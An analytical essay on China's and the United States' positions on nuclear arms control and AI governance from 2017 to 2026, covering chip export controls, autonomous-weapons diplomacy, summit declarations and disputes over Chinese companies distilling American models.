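Trump said in mid-October 2026 that he was talking to Russia and China about "denuclearisation". Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 16 October that China's forces were on a completely different scale, and that asking China to join "so-called disarmament talks" at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible (孟, 2026, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*, in Chinese).

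Five weeks later, on 19 November, Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They issued a four-point declaration, which appears in full in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It does not mention AI. The first three points cover United Nations reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and commit their countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

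The declaration sets no limit on any arsenal and does not commit the three countries to negotiate limits later. It gives no timetable for the dialogue and does not say which officials will meet. China had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war, along with the other four recognised nuclear powers, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). China did not have to change its position on proliferation either, since it has an interest in keeping its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. In his October speech, Li had accused an unnamed state, clearly Japan, of accumulating plutonium it did not need.

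In his own remarks, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, as China has since 1963. He attracted more attention by not repeating the demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, an omission the Arms Control Association noticed. He also proposed mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, but the declaration did not include them.

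Trump suggested that China had set a condition for stopping its buildup. He told Fox News that morning that China was building weapons quickly and that he would love it to stop. He said the Chinese reply "okay" and then ask whether he will reduce American weapons by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing for me to do".

If Chinese officials did ask for this, they had moved a long way from Fu's position. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its active stockpile, still almost three times China's number. China would also have replaced a vague condition with a number the two sides could negotiate. But the evidence for the request is weak. In the longer version of the interview in AiF's *Трамп допустил инспекции ядерных арсеналов США, России и Китая*, Trump begins with "if you told me" to cut 2,000 weapons, and he does not say who "they" are. He may have been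 imagining a negotiation. After the summit he made a similar point to Reuters, in *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, with the example of a country that has 4,000 weapons and gives up half. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed any such request.

### How far China has moved

China changed its position on the format. It had refused three-way nuclear talks since 2019, and in 1971 it had turned down a conference of the five nuclear powers because all other countries would be excluded. In Shenzhen it agreed to a dialogue limited to the three largest nuclear powers. Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟* reports that, according to an analysis in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, this is the main significance of the pledge.

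There is little sign that China has changed its position on limits. Mao had ruled out disarmament talks, which are different from a dialogue on reducing risks, so her statement is consistent with the declaration. Xi may have left out the usual demand because he was the host and wanted a friendly meeting. Li had repeated it only a month earlier, and Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* still describes it as China's position. Xi's omission is weak evidence that China has abandoned the position in the white paper, especially since he made no concessions.

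The two governments also described the plan differently beforehand. After Rubio called Foreign Minister Wang Yi in November, the State Department said that both had agreed on the importance of leaders' talks for "denuclearisation". According to Sputnik's *中美外长强调无核化谈判的重要性* (2026), Chinese state television reported that they had discussed bilateral relations and contacts between the leaders. Trump went to Shenzhen hoping to begin talks on limiting nuclear weapons, and China agreed to discuss nuclear risks.

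The United States was also an obstacle to limits. Trump said after the summit that Xi agreed with the concept but that it would be "very hard" for an American president to give up half his weapons. The United States is modernising its entire nuclear force. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that Washington is more interested in stopping the growth of China's arsenal than in making the cuts China has asked for, but they have not tested that conclusion by making a detailed offer of their own.

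The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed smaller agreements that would reduce risk. Under one of them, the United States and China would notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. China already has such an agreement with Russia, so it cannot regard all information sharing as too dangerous for a smaller nuclear power. Accepting the same rule with Washington would be a small concession and would show whether the new dialogue had a practical purpose. The talks could also end as the 2023 talks did, since the United States still sells arms to Taiwan.

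## 2017 to 2023: military AI rules and chip controls

In April 2018, a year before it first refused three-way nuclear talks, China proposed its own arms-control rule for AI. The rule concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Government experts had begun discussing these weapons in Geneva in November 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's protocols restrict particular arms, and its members decide by consensus.

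On 13 April, the last day of the experts' second meeting, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham (2018), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recounts in *Report on Activities* that campaigners then questioned the delegation and learned that China supported a ban on use but not on development or production. The campaign still listed China among 26 countries in favour of a ban, but with an asterisk. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel rejected any new treaty.

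China was offering to restrict the use of weapons but not their development, much as it had in 1964, when it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and went on building them. Members of the same convention had done something similar in 1995, when they agreed not to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people but did not ban developing them. China had named that protocol as a model in 2016. A ban on development would also be hard to verify, because software that helps a drone recognise a truck is as useful to a delivery company as to an army.

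### Five conditions

Two days before the meeting ended, few delegates could have predicted the Chinese proposal from China's own position paper, which had come out shortly before. The paper no longer endorsed a binding protocol, as China's 2016 paper had, and it defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features:

- the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill;
- no human intervenes or controls it at any point in its task;
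- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Under China's later papers, the ban would apply only to a weapon with all five characteristics. A drone that hunts for tanks and destroys them without human approval has the first two. But the ban would not cover it if its operator could call it back or if it could tell a tank from a bus. The laws of war already forbid attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians, so the ban would add little to them.

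The ban would also have required little sacrifice from China. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the Chinese military prizes centralised control and hesitates to give even its own people much autonomy. It is unlikely to want a weapon that nobody can stop. Its 2011 dictionary of military terms defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. On the day China called for the ban, its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

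Kania called this position strategically ambiguous, since China could side with the countries that wanted a ban and still develop nearly any weapon it liked. She also raised the possibility that Beijing wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose militaries have to pay more attention to public opinion. That motive is hard to test, because a government that sincerely wanted a modest ban would have made the same statements.

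Later scholars have mostly agreed that China's position is ambiguous. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relation between people and weapons. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, studied official, military and academic writing in China and concluded that Chinese actors use ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security. They also found a real debate about ethics, so the position is not only meant for foreign audiences.

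China has defended its definition as the practical choice. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, China (2022) argued that the technology has many civilian uses, and that a wider discussion would create more disagreements and make any result harder to reach. By then it had also proposed a second category for weapons that countries could use under regulation. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* objects that any weapon lacking one of the five features could operate autonomously as long as human involvement was "appropriate", a word each army could interpret for itself.

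China's defence of its position is reasonable as diplomacy, because five military powers had refused any treaty. But an agreement that affects no weapon anyone plans to build would achieve little. In its *Working paper* (2025) for a meeting that November, the Chinese government still called the convention irreplaceable, though the talks had not produced a protocol.

### The 2021 position paper

In December 2021 China widened the discussion from autonomous weapons to all military uses of AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" or use AI to pursue hegemony. It also called for humans to be able to suspend a weapon at any time and for "self-restraint" in research and development. Self-restraint in research would come close to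 a capability limit, but the paper set no threshold, and neither did the 2025 white paper.

China also objected to American policy in the same paper, opposing "overstretching the notion of national security", calling for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science, and asserting every country's right to technological progress and peaceful uses. Ten days later the UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution containing the same complaint about export-control groups. Beijing was making this argument about AI ten months before the American chip controls, so the controls cannot have been its origin, though they may have convinced more people in China that it was true.

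The paper also asked countries to reduce the "proliferation risks" of military AI. China was complaining about who decides which military applications to withhold, not claiming that everyone should have all of them.

### What the chip controls restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rules also covered some goods made abroad with American technology and required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip factories. The bureau acted alone, without waiting for the older international export-control groups to agree.

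The main chip control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

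The speed at which chips exchange data matters because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips that constantly share results. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, scored 4,992 for processing power and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell China chips with any amount of processing power as long as they exchanged data at less than 600 gigabytes a second.

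Other thresholds applied to factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer with non-planar transistors, working-memory chips of 18 nanometres or finer, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. The bureau would normally refuse equipment licences for Chinese-owned factories making any of these, and would decide case by case for foreign-owned factories in China.

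The bureau revised the chip rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the condition about data exchange and added a test for performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 and an area of 270 square millimetres would have a density of about 5.92, just enough to fall under the new rule. Without that test, a buyer could have combined three such chips to match one that scored 4,800.

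| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required, normally refused for China | Score of 4,800 or more, and data exchange of 600 gigabytes a second or more | Data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more |
| Seller notifies the bureau, which decides within 25 days | None | Somewhat weaker data-centre chips and a few very powerful gaming chips |
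| Buyers | In China | In China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and companies based there wherever they operate |

After the revision, Nvidia could no longer get around the rule by slowing the links between chips. Its newer H100 scored more than 15,000, over three times the limit. If the limit stays fixed while the best chips keep improving, the gap between the chips China may buy and those Americans may buy grows without any new decision in Washington. This locks in the American lead unless Chinese companies can make equally good chips themselves, which the controls on factory equipment were meant to prevent. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, and in the 2023 rule the bureau asked for comments on how to regulate the companies that rent them out.

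### The stated purpose

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons and electronic warfare, and monitor its own citizens. It also noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau put more stress on frontier models, arguing that the restricted chips could train models useful for targeting, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks.

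One purpose of the chip controls was to hinder China's nuclear weapons work. The bureau cited an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, and said that supercomputers were helping Chinese scientists design and test nuclear weapons. The 1996 test ban had left computer simulation legal, which already favoured the well-funded American laboratories. The United States added to that advantage by withholding the best machines from China, though it could fairly answer that it had no duty to sell computers to a country that was expanding its nuclear arsenal.

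### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. At the Special Competitive Studies Project's technology summit, he said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022). He said that was no longer enough, and that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ...".

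Sullivan's remark is the best public evidence for Beijing's reading of American motives, because he was a senior official setting out policy and he named the lead itself as the goal. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the bureau quoted the remark at a public briefing on 13 October to explain the rule's new approach. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), from another American law firm, described the approach as "technology containment". American officials avoided the word "containment", while Chinese officials favoured it. Lamb (2022) soon cited the speech in an opinion piece about America's "Cold War mentality" on the website of the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

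US officials replied that the controls were narrow and aimed at military use. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that they kept a "clear focus on military applications". The bureau called its approach calibrated and said it did not want to interfere unduly with trade. The rules did exempt most consumer chips, and they left the large majority of chips unrestricted.

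The controls covered a narrow range of products, but they restricted the most capable chips for everyone in China, including universities studying proteins as well as missile designers. The bureau applied them this broadly because, it argued, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces made it hard for an American seller to tell where a product would end up.

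Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the bureau cited, national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. American law therefore ties security to leadership more closely than Raimondo's answer suggests, and on that view her position and Sullivan's are consistent. Chinese officials can accept that the American concern about military use is sincere and still conclude that Washington wants to keep China behind.

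Sullivan's speech does not establish the motive behind proposals for shared limits on AI. He was defending a measure to deny technology to others, and did not ask the United States to slow down. Anyone who cites his remark as evidence that American safety proposals are a pretext has to assume that the people making them share his aim.

### The Political Declaration and The Hague

Four months after the chip controls, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action on 16 February 2023. The call was a general text about using AI responsibly and in line with international law, and it did not require any country to give anything up.

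On the same day, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the version it opened for endorsement in November, states should review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and reduce unintended bias. They should also train operators not to trust a system too readily, define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, bans no weapon, and provides for no inspections. About 50 countries had endorsed it by early 2024, but China had not.

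Beijing did not publish a detailed explanation. The declaration's content was probably not the main obstacle, since China had already called for legal compliance, training, human control and the ability to suspend a weapon in its 2021 paper. But Washington had written the declaration, drawing on existing Pentagon policy, and was inviting others to sign. China had objected for decades to missile export rules that it had no part in writing. In The Hague, its representative, Tan Jian, said countries should work through the United Nations and not seek absolute military advantage or hegemony through AI. Relations were also unusually bad because the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon less than two weeks earlier.

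The later summits give some support to the idea that China cared more about who wrote a text and where it was negotiated than about its content. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, among other things. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the same principle of human control over nuclear weapons in a bilateral statement with Biden. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, but evidently not to that principle.

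At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final text. China again did not endorse it, and this time neither did the United States, which was now refusing conduct rules it had helped to promote three years earlier.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's general programme for AI, on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its chip rules. He did so in Beijing at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Officials must have prepared the text well before the chip rules changed, so it was not a response to that change, but several clauses are plainly about American policy.

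The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems matters to a one-party state whose rivals often describe AI as a contest between democracies and autocracies. Taken literally, the clause would rule out an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992 as one of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

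In the next clauses, China asks countries to share knowledge about AI and release the technology publicly on open-source terms. This would help countries that are behind and weaken any company or government that depends on keeping its models private. Open release also fits poorly with China's call elsewhere in the initiative for joint efforts to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

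China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This objection extends its old complaint about supplier groups to AI, and would also apply to American efforts to get allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

The clause most relevant to the chip controls opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". China did not name the United States or define either term. Its own conduct was open to the same criticism, because from August 2023 it unilaterally required licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips.

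The last clause repeats the call for equality, with "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries and more say for developing ones. China supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations, where it can expect more countries to vote with it than in a group of rich democracies.

The initiative accepts some restraints on AI. It calls for testing systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control at all times, and prudence in military uses, above all by major countries. A government could adopt all of these measures without slowing its best developers, because the text sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

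### Bletchley

Two weeks later, on 1 November 2023, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or loss of control. They promised to study the risks together and said developers of the most capable systems had a particular responsibility for safety. The declaration also has a passage on helping developing countries build up their own AI, a Chinese priority.

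The timing shows that the chip dispute did not stop Beijing from endorsing a statement on AI's dangers that Western governments had largely shaped. The endorsement is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on AI, since the declaration contains none. China's delegate, the vice-minister of science and technology Wu Zhaohui, repeated in his speech that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies on testing new models before release.

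## 2024 to early September 2026: the first AI talks and the dispute over copying models

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They did not meet again while Biden was president.

Each government published its own account of the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, as the American leaders. Chhabra testified to the Senate for Anthropic a year later. Officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, also attended.

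China sent a delegation from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. The internet regulator writes most of China's binding AI rules, so the delegation included at least one body with power over Chinese developers. The Chinese account, which Geopolitechs (2024) reproduced in full, names Yang Tao as China's co-chair. Yang headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, but the ministry's arms-control department coordinates its AI policy. The choice suggests that Beijing saw the meeting partly as part of its relations with Washington.

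According to the American account, the United States stressed that AI must be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without specifying the misuse. China argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and then turned to the chip controls. The official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), reports that China made clear its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". The Associated Press report on PBS, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, translates "repression" more mildly as "pressure". Neither government's account mentions the other's complaint.

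Beijing had a recent reason to bring up restrictions, because Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was planning to protect the most advanced American models, and not only chips, from China and Russia. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, which carried the Reuters story, quotes an American official as saying that the two countries were competing to shape AI rules but that some might be "embraced by all countries". One candidate was a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which American officials were already urging China to join, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024).

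### The pledge on nuclear decisions

Biden and Xi agreed on that rule six months later in Lima, on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024) reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point.

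China had suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July, and in September it had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained the same principle. When a reporter in Lima asked Jake Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its mind, he replied only that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now they did, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

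The rule was easy for China to accept because it required almost no concessions. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI. The Chinese Communist Party insists on controlling its armed forces, so it is especially unlikely to let software decide on a nuclear war. The rule applies equally to both countries, whatever the size of their arsenals, and leaves each free to build more warheads and better AI. It includes no inspections, so China did not have to reveal where its weapons are or how it would launch them. The two leaders also issued the rule jointly, unlike the declaration the United States made in The Hague.

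The pledge also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data, reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterstrike, and a president with ten minutes to decide approves it. The AI system may have largely determined the decision even though a human made it. A rule for warning systems would be more useful but much harder to agree on, because each government would have to describe how its system works.

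Sullivan defended the pledge by saying "you need to start somewhere". He thought the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field. That is a fair defence of a modest rule, but the pledge required China to give up no more than it did in 1964, when it promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

The two leaders reached their agreement despite the chip controls, which it left unchanged. In his opening remarks that day, Xi said that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan answered that the policy had protected American security and "enhanced our innovation edge". A moment earlier he had justified the controls by their military purpose, so he was again citing both security and America's technological lead.

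### Resolutions and action plans

The Lima readout also mentions that China and the United States had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted the American-led resolution in March 2024 and the Chinese-led one in July, both without a vote. The American text deals mainly with how AI systems should behave, asking governments to promote systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy and that respect human rights. The Chinese text is mainly about access to AI. It asks richer countries to help poorer ones with training, technology and infrastructure, and calls for a "non-discriminatory" business environment.

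Neither resolution is binding or deals with military AI, so each government could support the other's without changing any policy. Washington could endorse the word "non-discriminatory" and keep its chip controls because the resolution does not define the term. The resolutions still show that in 2024 China was willing to support an American-drafted AI text if it came through the United Nations and did not restrict any particular country.

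In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published national AI plans three days apart. The American plan, *Winning the Race*, opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It recommends cutting regulation, building data centres, selling American AI to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly. It also recommends countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI rules.

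The American plan supports the Chinese claim that the United States seeks dominance, but weakens the claim that it uses safety proposals to do so. Dominance was now the declared aim, so nobody had to infer it from a speech. The plan included some research on controlling AI and some testing of frontier models, but it did not use safety to justify dominance or ask any country, including China, to slow down. A government trying to hide a bid for dominance behind a safety proposal would hardly have declared that aim without making such a proposal.

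Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. It covers computing infrastructure, data, technical standards, open-source software and help for developing countries, and it supports UN bodies on AI. The plan calls for risk assessment and safety testing but, like the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, sets no limit on how capable a model may become. In his speech Li warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

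### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi told the same conference that AI should not be a solo performance. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and governance and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

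The 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), but the United States is not a member.

Beijing presents the organisation as the alternative to rules made by a few rich countries. *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, describes it as a response to calls from the Global South. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) contrasts it with American export controls and describes two paths for governing AI, an open one centred on the new body and an American one centred on withholding technology.

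The contrast is fair in one respect, since any state may join the new organisation, unlike the supplier groups. For a country with few chips and no large AI company, help with training and models is more useful than another declaration on risk. But the organisation has 29 founders, barely more than the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Governments that join now must accept an agreement already settled by China and its first partners, a mild version of what China disliked about the missile regime. China also told the Americans in Geneva that the United Nations should be the main channel, then founded a separate body in Shanghai, though the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony.

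In February 2025 China had also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other governments' safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it places no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. They think the government supports it mainly to take part in global discussions, although several of the association's experts seem worried about catastrophic risks. The same could be true of the new organisation. As the ministry describes it, the organisation has no power to inspect laboratories or limit models, so although it competes with American export controls for the goodwill of developing countries, it does not offer another way to restrain the most capable systems.

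### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The official dialogue on AI lapsed when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants at the university's centre for AI governance, welcomed the talks but noted that neither side had published an agenda.

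Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Trump chose to lead the American side, gave the fullest explanation. He told CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He said the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", and called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". In another interview, he said Washington would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

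Bessent's protocol resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than the test ban, because China would be one of the countries allowed to have the technology. China has been comfortable in that position since 1992. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including criminals, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private and sell access. A strict rule to keep powerful models from non-state actors would therefore disrupt Chinese companies more, even if both governments sincerely feared terrorists.

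Secretary of State Marco Rubio was blunter when an interviewer in Beijing asked him on 14 May whether the United States should sell AI chips to China. According to NBC News' *Read the full transcript* (2026), he said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States. He said of the areas where America was ahead, "We want to keep that dominance." He did not blame Beijing for wanting the same thing and said China was doing what he would do if he were a Chinese leader.

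Ommcom News' *US Must Stay Ahead Of China In AI* (2026) reports that Rubio told lawmakers on 2 June that the United States could not afford to lose its technological edge to China. Later that month Bessent called the possibility of China surpassing the United States the "biggest risk" of AI, according to an article on Senator Banks's website (2026). Bessent's remarks are better evidence for the Chinese objection than Sullivan's 2022 speech, because Bessent was preparing to negotiate about safety while Sullivan was defending export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably expect Bessent to reject any safety rule that narrowed the American lead.

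Yet Washington was loosening its chip controls at the time. During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in all. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, which far exceeded the 2022 limit. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May, when the Fudan analysis appeared. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy because "they want to develop their own".

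The Fudan paper objected that he was ignoring the conditions. The American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese buyers feared someone might tamper with them. The paper argued that accepting these terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. These are serious worries about equipment that runs a country's data centres. Beijing still had some choice in how short of compute its companies were, and it valued independence from American suppliers enough to accept slower progress in the meantime.

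### The accusations of copying

Three weeks before the summit, the White House had opened a second dispute, over distillation, which is the training of one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation saves a company much of the time and computing power that the stronger model's developer spent learning to produce good answers, though it does not give the company that model's internal parameters. The method therefore attracts companies that cannot buy enough chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies turned to it as Washington tightened the chip controls.

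OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train rival models in this way and do not offer their services in China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). The same month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models by new and better-hidden methods. Google's security researchers described similar attempts to distil its Gemini model, according to Just Security.

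The American government took up the accusation in April. On the 22nd a House of Representatives committee approved a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent government agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He promised to help American companies detect and resist these campaigns. He also warned that copied models gain an unfair cost advantage and can lose the safeguards of the originals, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

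The memorandum named no company. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "utterly groundless" the following day, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). Three weeks later, Xi received Trump as planned.

The dispute sharpened in July. On the 16th Moonshot released Kimi K3, claiming world-class results on several tests. Kratsios accused the company of distilling Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale. On the 21st Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, and American officials talked about an investigation and sanctions.

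### What the commerce ministry said

China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July that the American accusations and threats lacked evidence, had no legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It called them "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the full text as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

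The ministry used the word "hegemonic" for accusations and threatened sanctions against Chinese companies, not for a proposal for shared limits on AI. Quoting it as Beijing's opinion of AI safety is therefore a misuse. In the last paragraph, the ministry asks Washington to honour what the two presidents had agreed in May and to "strengthen dialogue and communication on AI", so it also wanted the safety talks to go ahead.

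The ministry's main factual argument was that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them, and that some were already world-leading. The short interval makes it unlikely that a company copied everything from the latest American model, but it does not rule out some copying. A developer can distil one American model after another while it builds its own, and can use the newest one only in the last stage of training.

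The ministry also argued that distillation is common. It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The translator's note points out that in the same statement, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and defended distillation as normal. The two arguments are compatible, but they do not address what Moonshot did, and the statement never names the company.

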